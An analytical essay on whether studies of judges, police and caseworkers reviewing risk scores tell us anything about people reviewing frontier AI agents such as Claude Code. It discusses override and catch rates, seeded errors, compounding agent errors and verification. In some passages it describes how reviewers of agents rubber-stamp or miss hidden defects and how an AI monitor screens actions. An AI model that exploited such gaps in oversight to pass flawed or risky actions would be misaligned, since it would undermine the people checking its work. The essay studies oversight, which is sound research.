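# Does the evidence on human review of risk scores apply to frontier AI?

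## What is being reviewed, and how to tell whether review works

In human review of artificial intelligence (AI), a person checks a particular AI output or action and can reject or change it. Many laws rely on such review. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people work with algorithms. Green concluded that the great majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably do the checking the policies expect.

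Much of the evidence on human review concerns risk scores. A risk score is a number or category, computed from a fixed set of facts about a person, that predicts an outcome such as missing a court date or defaulting on a loan. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which write text and code and can use software tools. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. People now review the work of agents too, but the pessimism about human review of risk scores may not apply there.

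Reviewers can fail by rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without scrutiny that could have led to a rejection. They can also override badly, where an override is a decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Researchers often trace rubber-stamping to automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and look less hard for contrary evidence. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

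### A risk score and a coding agent

Since 1976, Kentucky has used algorithms to assess people awaiting trial. The version used from March 2011 to mid-2013 was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, most of them about criminal history. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points assigned to each answer.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address, or less than a year in the area | 2 |
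| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a felony of class A, B or C | 1 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Active warrant for failing to appear, or an earlier failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanor | 2 |
| Earlier failure to appear on a criminal traffic charge | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor convictions | 2 |
| Earlier felony convictions | 1 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime | 1 |
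| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. A defendant would score 13, the top of the moderate band, with a new charge while another case is pending (7 points), earlier misdemeanor convictions (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified local address (2). Lacking a verified means of support as well would raise the total to 14 and change the label to high.

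*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how the score reached a judge. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the risk points and telephoned the judge within 24 hours of the booking. The officer described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could mention the risk band but did not give the total. The judge decided on bail in a few minutes. In June 2011 a new state law required officers to report the band and recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate bands. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

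A coding agent gives its reviewer something quite different. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, to find out why customers cannot log in to a website and fix the problem. In its plan mode, the agent reads the program's files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan without editing the source code. The plan might contain a diagnosis, a list of files to change, and a rationale, meaning the reasons a system gives in words for its output. The developer can approve the plan, send it back for more work, or rewrite it in a text editor.

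Once the developer has approved the plan, the agent starts to act. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve that one action before the agent carries it out. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions. In this mode, a second AI model checks actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

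The Kentucky judge heard a one-word label, based on twelve fixed facts, about one kind of future event. The developer gets pages of text and a series of commands, on whatever task comes up. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, draws much the same contrast between tools that make narrow predictions in a simplified form and models that perform a broad range of functions. But the judge and the developer each make the final decision, and each can reject what the system gives them in a few seconds.

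### When a finding transfers

Green wrote about government algorithms, so that shared position alone does not show that reviewers who fail on risk scores will also fail on frontier AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to take the older research seriously and reasons to doubt that it is enough. It points out that decades of work on automation in aviation and nuclear power dealt with similar questions, but that the scale, complexity and opacity of today's models and agents bring new challenges.

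A finding about human review of risk scores applies to frontier AI if what caused it is also present there. This is a better test than how much the two tasks resemble each other, which cannot settle the question.

The EDPS describes several causes that can stop an operator from correcting a wrong output, including a lack of authority. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm operated. A developer working on a personal project can refuse any command, so failures caused by a lack of authority give no reason to expect failure there. The EDPS also notes that operators may feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data. A developer who asks for code in an unfamiliar programming language is in that situation, so failures with this cause should also occur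 there.

People may also make mistakes because they are inexperienced. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, and 20 of them used novices. If those participants went wrong because they did not know the subject, their results are a poor guide to how professional programmers or experienced judges would do.

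The causal test has two limits. If something that made review of risk scores fail is absent from frontier AI, the old finding is no longer evidence about the new case, but review may still fail there because frontier AI may bring causes of failure that no risk score had. The test also depends on studies that identify causes, which is harder than recording failures. A score and a recommendation often arrive together, which makes it hard to tell which one influenced the reviewer. Albright could separate their effects because Kentucky introduced a recommendation in June 2011 without changing how it calculated the score, and found that the recommendation by itself changed judges' decisions.

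### The override rate and what it hides

Whether review works depends on how many bad outputs the reviewer stops and how many good ones the reviewer throws away in the process. Three quantities describe this:

- *p* is the share of outputs that are bad.
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects.
- *f* is the false rejection rate, the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects.

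The override rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer rejects, combines them:

override rate = *p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Here *p*·*d* counts the bad outputs rejected and (1 − *p*)·*f* the good ones. The share of all outputs that are bad and get through is

*p*·(1 − *d*)

Suppose 5% of outputs are bad, so a batch of 10,000 contains 500 bad outputs and 9,500 good ones. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who rejects 5% of outputs at random and one who approves everything.

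| Reviewer | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | Override rate | Bad outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (*d* = 1, *f* = 0) | 500 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Random (*d* = *f* = 0.05) | 25 | 475 | 5% | 475 |
| Approves everything (*d* = *f* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 500 |

The perfect reviewer and the random reviewer both override 5% of outputs, but the perfect reviewer lets no bad outputs through, while the random reviewer lets through bad outputs amounting to 4.75% of everything they review. The random reviewer is hardly better than the one who approves everything, and out of 10,000 outputs overrides 475 good ones to stop 25 bad ones.

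An approval rate alone therefore cannot prove rubber-stamping. But a reviewer cannot catch more bad outputs than they reject, so if *p* is known, the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by *p*. Someone who rejects 3% of outputs when 5% are bad has caught at most 60% of the bad ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and interprets this as a sign that many approve by reflex. That may be right, but if at most 3% of the commands were bad, users who review every command carefully could also produce this figure.

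*Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies use AI, still presents the override rate and "override accuracy" as core indicators of well-judged trust. If override accuracy means the share of overrides that were correct, it distinguishes the reviewers in the table, with the perfect reviewer scoring 100% and the random one 5%. But it doesn't measure the catch rate. A reviewer who rejects one blatant error out of every hundred bad outputs, and nothing else, has perfect override accuracy and a catch rate of 1%. The paper also treats it as rubber-stamping when agents finish most of their work without review and the rate of review keeps falling, but the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved and their users had noticed.

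A high catch rate proves little on its own either. A reviewer who rejects everything has *d* = 1 but also *f* = 1, and is useless. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, address this with signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity to errors from a general readiness to report them. Raees and Papangelis likewise count accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice as separate errors, and they excluded studies that measured only agreement with the AI from their review.

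Laboratory studies can reveal more about a reviewer's reasoning by asking for the reviewer's answer before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats it as over-reliance when a person abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and as under-reliance when a person keeps a wrong answer despite the AI's correct advice. If the person's first answer matches the AI's, reliance can't be measured, because the person may simply have agreed. This method works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to set money bail, but it is awkward for a coding agent, because a developer who first had to write the program would have little use for the agent. Some researchers instead test whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes.

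### Seeded errors and later outcomes

In ordinary work nobody knows which outputs are bad, so the catch rate can't be calculated from the records. One remedy is the seeded error, a known bad output placed among the real ones to test whether reviewers catch it. Airports routinely do this with software that inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer responds. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 officers at a European airport. Roughly 100 events per officer were enough for a fairly reliable score if the fake threats were hard enough to find. The scores also predicted how well officers did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

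Measuring one reviewer this way takes a long time. The airport put fake threats into 2.9% of its images, and at that rate a reviewer must see about 3,400 items to meet 100 seeded ones. That is roughly seven working weeks for a developer who answers a hundred prompts a day. The test can also change how reviewers perform. People tend to miss rare things, so adding threats may sharpen their attention, and the officers knew that the system was monitoring them. Fake threats also measure only the catch rate. A tester must include items known to be harmless to find the false rejection rate.

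In its guidance *Human review*, the ICO, the British data protection regulator, asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. It also offers "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for testing whether people follow good advice and correct poor advice in every high-risk use of AI.

It is easier to plant a known error in some outputs than in others. An unrequested command to delete a company's customer database is bad whatever happens next. A risk band is a forecast about one person, and no one can show in advance that it is wrong, but an experimenter can plant a miscount of the points. Courts have made such miscounts by accident. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who used calculation mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that the erroneous recommendations affected actual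 sentences.

The alternative to seeding is to wait for later outcomes. McKay points out that in bail, lending and similar decisions, outcomes can expose bad recommendations that were followed, but many mistaken rejections of good ones stay hidden. If a judge releases a defendant who then fails to appear, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge rejects a recommendation of release and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court. A rejected command leaves no outcome either, but a tester can run it in an isolated copy of the system and watch what it does. Waiting for outcomes works less well for approved code, because a flaw in it may surface months later or not at all.

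### Three possible answers

The findings on risk scores may apply more strongly to frontier AI, if all the causes of failure are still present and the new systems strengthen them. They may apply in part, if only some of the causes are still present. Or they may not apply, if the failures came from features of courts, benefit offices and banks that have no counterpart in work with frontier AI. In that case the older studies would not be evidence for or against human review of frontier AI, and researchers would have to measure catch rates and false rejection rates on the new systems.

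A list of differences is a poor guide to the answer, because a single difference can make review harder in one way and easier in another. A coding agent's plan takes far longer to read than the word "moderate", but it also gives the developer something to check, whereas the Kentucky judge never heard the points behind the label.

A fall in the catch rate would not always mean more harm, either. Suppose 5% of an older system's outputs are bad and reviewers catch 60% of those. Then 2% of all its outputs are bad and get through. If 1% of a newer system's outputs are bad and reviewers catch 20% of those, that figure falls to 0.8%, even though review has become much worse. But this calculation counts every bad output equally, and one approved command that wipes a database can do more harm than a hundred small bugs.

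## What studies of bail, welfare and credit scoring found

Studies of how people review risk scores in police stations, courts and child-protection offices have found very different results. Spanish police officers almost never changed a computed score. Bail judges in one American city rejected more than half of the recommendations to jail someone, and most of the judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. In Wisconsin, a judge who often departed from a risk tool tended to make better decisions than the tool alone would have. Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many scores that a software fault had corrupted.

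All these reviewers were checking tools that made errors. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on judges and risk tools and report that six pretrial tools had an "area under the curve" (AUC) of between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to miss court or reoffend than to a randomly chosen one who does neither. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. These tools therefore rank roughly three in ten such pairs the wrong way round.

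### Police who kept the score

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will do so again. An officer goes through an online form with the woman reporting him and marks each item as present or not present. The items include the use of weapons, the man's jealousy or drug use, and whether the woman depends on him for money. A formula weights the answers and adds them up, and the total puts the case in one of five bands: unappreciated, low, medium, high or extreme. The band determines the protection she gets, from an occasional discreet check to a guard on her house.

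Officers kept VioGén's risk band in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in both Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Eticas, which audits algorithms, concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and let it replace their own judgement.

The figure is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it looks, because officers may raise a band but not lower it. An officer who thinks a case is less dangerous than the score implies has to keep the score, and is recorded as agreeing with it. Assuming every change was right, officers caught half of the errors they could correct if 10% of bands were too low, but only a fifth if 25% were.

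Officers also help produce the score they then review, because they decide items such as whether a man's jealousy counts as extreme. An officer who is worried about a case can mark the doubtful items as present, and will then have less reason to change the result. The Kentucky judges, who only heard a label over the telephone, could not influence the score in this way.

Some officers may still have deferred too much to the software. AlgorithmWatch reports that few of them had training in gender-based violence and that, according to critics, some relied on the software blindly. It also describes the case of a woman in Castellón who reported her husband's threats to the police in February 2018. The officer entered her answers into VioGén and issued a report of low risk. When she asked a judge to forbid the man to see their two daughters, the judge refused, partly because of that estimate. Seven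 months later he killed both girls. Until the police added a check for children at risk to VioGén in March 2019, reviewers had to notice that danger without the system's help.

Deaths like these cannot show how carefully officers reviewed scores in general. A leaked document from Spain's judicial council showed that 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had been in the lowest bands. But according to Eticas, 94% of all active cases in 2015 were in the two lowest bands, so about 14 deaths in 15 would fall there even if the bands carried no information about who would be killed. This raises serious doubt about the score as a predictor of killings, though its designers did not build it to predict them.

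The 95% figure is also old. The 2019 version of VioGén added a separate calculation of the risk of homicide, which can automatically raise the risk band, so officers may now have fewer low scores to correct. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set up another protocol in January 2025.

In Polish job centres, a computer sorted unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks there also rarely changed the result.

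### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

Other reviewers often override scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crimes, and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The report also contained facts the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless.

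The judges did not rubber-stamp the recommendations. They rejected 18% overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. To assess the overrides, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, the algorithm would have released the 80% with the lowest scores. If the defendants the judge released misbehaved more often than the algorithm's would have, the judge was worse at telling who was risky. Using the same release rate keeps leniency out of the comparison, since wanting to release more people is not a mistake in prediction.

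The difficulty is that the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and no record shows what they would have done. Angelova and colleagues estimated it in four steps:

1. They took all defendants with scores at or below some cutoff. This is the group that the algorithm would release.
2. For each judge, they calculated the share of this group that the judge released, and the share of those released who then misbehaved. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, and the judges saw similar mixes of people.
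3. They plotted the 62 judges on a graph, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released the whole group would leave nobody's behaviour hidden. The height of the line at 100% therefore estimates how often the whole group would misbehave.
4. They repeated this for other cutoffs, to cover release rates from just under 70% to 100%.

The method depends on the line continuing in the same direction beyond the points. In this city the line seldom had to be extended far, because many judges released almost everyone with a low score. The method also relies heavily on the random assignment of judges. When the researchers ignored the random assignment and allowed for every possible behaviour by the jailed defendants, the share of judges who were worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

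By the full method, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. At the same release rate, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked the same number of defendants at random, although the margin of error is wide.

A calculation from the study's averages shows how a judge can do worse than chance. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have misbehaved. For every 1,000 defendants, that is about 132 cases of misconduct among the 830 released, and about 147 if judges had released all 1,000. The 170 people they jailed would have added about 15 cases, a rate of about 9%. Judges therefore seem to have jailed people who were safer, on average, than those they released. The 9% is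 very rough, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change it a lot.

The judges may have had aims other than reducing misconduct, even though the law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers repeated the analysis with different kinds of misconduct, with the social cost of each offence, and separately by the defendant's race, age and education and the seriousness of the charge. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge with an unusual private aim could still count as a poor predictor, but this is unlikely to explain most of the result.

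The study measures the net effect of all of a judge's choices, so it does not give a catch rate. A judge who caught many bad recommendations could still have a negative net effect by rejecting even more good ones.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and this was not just luck. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse than another's in the first half of the period was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. Experience and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told them apart. In hiring, by contrast, Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers with high override rates ended up with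 worse hires.

### A judge who did better than the tool

Research in Dane County, Wisconsin, points the other way on whether the algorithm or the person judges risk better. Researchers there ran the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in a criminal court. They tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge the PSA only in even-numbered cases.

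*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the PSA's recommendations with the judge's decisions in 1,891 cases from the trial. Because staff calculated the PSA for every case, the researchers could also see how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations she or he had not seen.

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
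|---|---|---|
| Neither called for cash bail | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both called for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the PSA called for cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge called for cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation, and showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The three-in-four agreement rate in the right-hand column therefore doesn't show how often the judge deferred to the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the PSA followed it, but in these data it is the rate without seeing it. VioGén has no comparison group of officers who decided without the score, so nobody can say how much of the officers' 95% agreement would have occurred anyway.

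Seeing the PSA did not improve the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: demanding cash bail from a person who would have behaved well without it, and not demanding it from a person who then misbehaved. The total rate of mistakes stayed about the same. Imai and colleagues had also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, with hints of more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated as risky. Both papers used interim data from one county.

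Following the PSA every time would have been worse than the judge's own decisions, because it would have required cash bail from many more people who would have behaved well without it. On balance, the judge's departures from the tool improved decisions for at least some of the outcomes, but seeing the recommendation did not make the judge better at choosing when to depart from it.

This is consistent with the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, because the two studies measured different things. Without seeing the PSA, the Dane County judge demanded cash bail in 25% of cases, while the PSA recommended it in 36%, so the PSA's greater strictness counted against it. Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in strictness by setting the algorithm to release defendants at the same rate as the judge. A tool can rank defendants by risk better than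 a judge does and still give worse recommendations because someone set its cutoff in the wrong place.

### How far a recommendation moves a judge

The choice of cutoff mattered in Kentucky too. Before June 2011, judges released 32% of defendants without money bail. The new law recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate risk bands, which held about 90% of cases. The legislature could have matched the cutoff to judges' existing practice, but it chose a far more lenient one.

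Albright compared cases in these two bands with high-risk cases, for which the law introduced no recommendation. After the change, release without money bail rose by about 50% in the low and moderate bands. Some of this rise might have come from judges who had ignored the risk band before the law made officers report it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the band in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff. Albright also looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. A judge could learn little new about them from the word "low", yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

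This is a large effect, but Kentucky judges still often overrode the recommendation. A 50% increase from about a third brings the rate to about half, so by this rough calculation judges set money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. A recommendation can strongly influence reviewers even if they override it very often, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of influence.

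A tool's influence may also fade. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) on a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to recommend alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and its effect on sentences shrank over time. The judges seem to have relied on the tool less as they got used to it, although people sometimes assume that reviewers start out careful and gradually stop checking a system's recommendations.

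Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter, and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. To get this result, they assumed that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score. If judges had useful information that the score lacked, and imprisoned the more dangerous people in each group, the simulation would make the tool look better than it was.

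### Agreement that follows the reviewer's preferences

A reviewer may accept the recommendations that suit them and reject the others. Their override rate can then look moderate and sensible even if their reasons have little to do with whether the recommendations are right.

There are signs of this in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac found that an offender's age, marital status and employment all predicted a lighter sentence than the tool implied, while black offenders tended to get longer ones. Some of the lighter sentences may have been proper, because a judge can weigh what an offender deserves as well as the risk of another crime. That reason doesn't justify longer sentences for black offenders, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest may be explained by bias against an out-group.

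The mid-Atlantic city is a cleaner test of bail decisions, because the law there gave judges a single aim. Their release rates still ranged from just above 70% to over 95% after the researchers adjusted for which shifts each judge worked. In a survey, the judges who did worse than the algorithm reported giving far more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail than the better judges did. The better judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

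An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested for the same problem in hiring and lending. Its 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking. They followed the advice of a discriminatory system about as readily as the advice of one built to be fair, and their own biases still affected whom they chose. Using professionals is an advantage over the many studies that rely on novices, but an experiment leaves out the colleagues, targets and consequences of a real bank.

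For anyone who hopes human review will remove discrimination, this result is worse than rubber-stamping. A reviewer who approves everything passes on the system's bias without adding any, but a selective reviewer can keep the biased recommendations they agree with and reject fair ones they don't.

### Screeners who caught wrong scores

The clearest success for human review comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether reports of child abuse or neglect should be investigated, and a tool gives them a score for the family's risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a period when a software fault miscalculated some of the information behind the scores. Screeners saw some wrong scores during that period, and the researchers could later work out the correct ones.

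The fault was accidental, but it worked much like errors planted to test the screeners. Screeners changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's allegations and could notice when a score did not fit them.

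The screeners followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, but they did not catch every error. Even a correct score was only a prediction, and a family with a correctly calculated low score may still have been dangerous. The screeners detected faulty calculations, and errors may be much harder to detect when a tool calculates correctly from misleading facts. Even so, the study is direct evidence against the view that people cannot review risk scores at all.

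### What caused the failures

The studies support five causes of poor human review, some more strongly than others. The table shows which causes depend on the output being a score.

| Cause | Does it depend on the output being a score? | Where it mainly lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the recommendation | No | Reviewer |
| Heavy workload | No | Institution |
| Fear of blame | No | Institution |
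| Private information used badly | Partly, because a score leaves out facts that the reviewer can see | Reviewer |
| Weak feedback | Partly, because detention hides whether a forecast was wrong | Institution |

Deference is the best known of these causes, but the evidence for it in court is modest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing research does not suggest judges rely too much on risk tools. They also cite a laboratory study in which people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In the mid-Atlantic city, the best evidence of deference is that the release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain. Defendants just above and just below that point should not differ much in risk, so the recommendation itself probably influenced the judges. Any clear recommendation could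 have the same effect, even without a score.

Workload is the explanation with the weakest support. Eticas cites a report that Spanish officers relied more on the computed band when the Covid-19 pandemic gave them more work, but it has no data on how this affected the women concerned. Bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city generally took less than five minutes, but the judges who beat the algorithm worked in the same court. Time pressure may make bad review more likely, but it cannot explain why some people did so much better than others under similar conditions.

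The case that incentives matter comes mainly from Kentucky. Albright notes that the public can blame a judge for a release that goes wrong but never learns of a needless detention. A recommendation to release makes release less risky for the judge, who can then blame the legislature if something goes wrong.

Albright uses this to separate two explanations. If recommendations only pass on information, the new law should not have affected judges who already knew the risk band. If recommendations reduce blame, release without money bail should have become more common in the low and moderate bands, and it did. However, the direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright mentions New York judges who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Kentucky judges may also have followed the recommendation because they felt a duty to respect the legislature's wishes.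 These explanations all concern the judge's position, so they could apply to a reviewer of any kind of output.

There is stronger evidence that reviewers use private information badly, meaning what the judge knows and the algorithm does not. Angelova and colleagues trained one model to predict the better judges' decisions and another to predict the worse judges' decisions, using only facts that the algorithm also used. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges did better than their model and the worse judges did worse than theirs. Whatever the judges added to the recorded facts therefore helped the better group and harmed the worse one.

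Some of the mistakes are visible in the records. The worse judges were much less likely than the better ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict it. The worse judges raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, but the researchers could predict only about one point of this from the facts in the reports, and much of the rest looks like inconsistency.

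Judges were inconsistent partly because they reacted to recent cases. After a judge had a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The fall came from the worse judges, while the better judges showed no clear change. Angelova and colleagues see this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright suggests instead that such a crime draws public attention to lenient judges and makes each release riskier for their careers. The data fit both explanations, so the cause could be the reviewer's own thinking or the institution the reviewer works in.

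A risk score is based on a short, fixed list of facts, so a reviewer usually needs information from outside that list to improve on it. The Pennsylvania screeners had the caller's story and used it well, but most of the bail judges had a page of extra facts and would have done better without them. If an output already took most of the relevant facts into account, there would be less room for extra information to improve or worsen a reviewer's decisions.

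Weak feedback may help explain why the worse judges did not improve with experience. In a laboratory study by Dressel and Farid (2018), ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well, but they learned after each case whether they had been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that people did considerably worse in studies without such immediate feedback. Bail judges get very little feedback, because when the police rearrest someone on release in the mid-Atlantic city, the new case generally goes to a different judge from the one who released the defendant. A court could fix that by sending judges regular reports on the people they released, but it could not tell them what the people they jailed would have done. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, and nobody can observe that for a defendant who is jailed.

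## Checking a complex output instead of a single number

The Kentucky judge had a single forecast to accept or reject, and no way to test it that day. A developer who asks an agent for a program may get 400 lines, and a mistake in any of them could break the program. The developer has far more to check than the judge did, but can also test the program by running it.

### How small error rates add up

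Suppose an agent finishes a task in 100 steps and gets each step wrong 1% of the time. Suppose too that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one error is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If errors are independent and any one of them makes the result flawed, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right will produce a flawed result in 18% of 20-step tasks, 63% of 100-step tasks and over 99% of 500-step tasks.

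Length makes a flawed output easier to reject but a sound one harder to confirm. Suppose 63% of outputs contain errors, and a reviewer notices each error 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer rejects any output in which they notice an error, they will reject 55% of all outputs, or 87% of the flawed ones. If they instead correct the errors they notice and approve everything, 18% of outputs will still contain an error.

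Real errors are seldom independent. Even with the example's average fixed at one error per output, the share of flawed outputs depends on how the errors are grouped. It is 1% if the agent misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, and 100% if every output contains exactly one error.

Review is usually easier when errors cluster in the same outputs, because fewer outputs are bad and each bad one gives the reviewer many chances to notice. The exception is a misunderstanding that affects the whole output. Suppose a manager asks for sales by region, and the agent groups them by the warehouse's region instead of the customer's. The tables will all agree with each other, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

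*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a paper on how people can verify a model's arguments, notes that smaller checks are easier to carry out but bring new sources of error. Dividing a long review among several people can therefore introduce new errors.

### Verifying instead of predicting

Unlike a judge reviewing a risk score, a developer can check much of an agent's work the day it arrives by running a program on examples with known answers, repeating a calculation or following a citation to its source. The developer can also keep the good parts and fix the rest, which isn't possible with a single rating such as "moderate". These checks also provide quick feedback, which bail judges almost entirely lack.

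How much a quick check can settle depends on the kind of output.

| Output | What a quick check can settle | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Whether the points add up | Whether this defendant will miss court |
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted |
| Code with good tests | Whether it works in the tested cases | Untested cases, readability, fit with the rest of the program |
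| Research paper | Whether the code runs and gives the reported figures | Whether the experiments support the conclusion, and whether it matters |
| Business strategy | Whether its figures match their sources | Whether the plan will work |

A formal proof is the easiest of these to verify. Its author writes it in a language that a proof checker such as Lean can process, and the program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. If the checker accepts a proof of 10,000 steps, the reviewer only has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, and doesn't have to worry about errors accumulating across the steps.

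Business strategies are among the hardest outputs to check. A strategy's main claim is usually a forecast, for example that competitors will not cut their prices. The reviewer is much like the bail judge, who also has to assess a forecast before the outcome is known, but the reviewer has many more pages to read.

People may not carry out a useful check even when one is available. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks or never produced evidence that would have exposed the fault, and others saw such evidence and misread it. For example, a person who tries a calendar program on three ordinary dates learns nothing about how it handles 29 February, so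 if the fault is there, the check is little better than rubber-stamping, even if it takes effort.

Length alone does not stop people from objecting, since Claude Code users reject an agent's plans more often than its individual commands.

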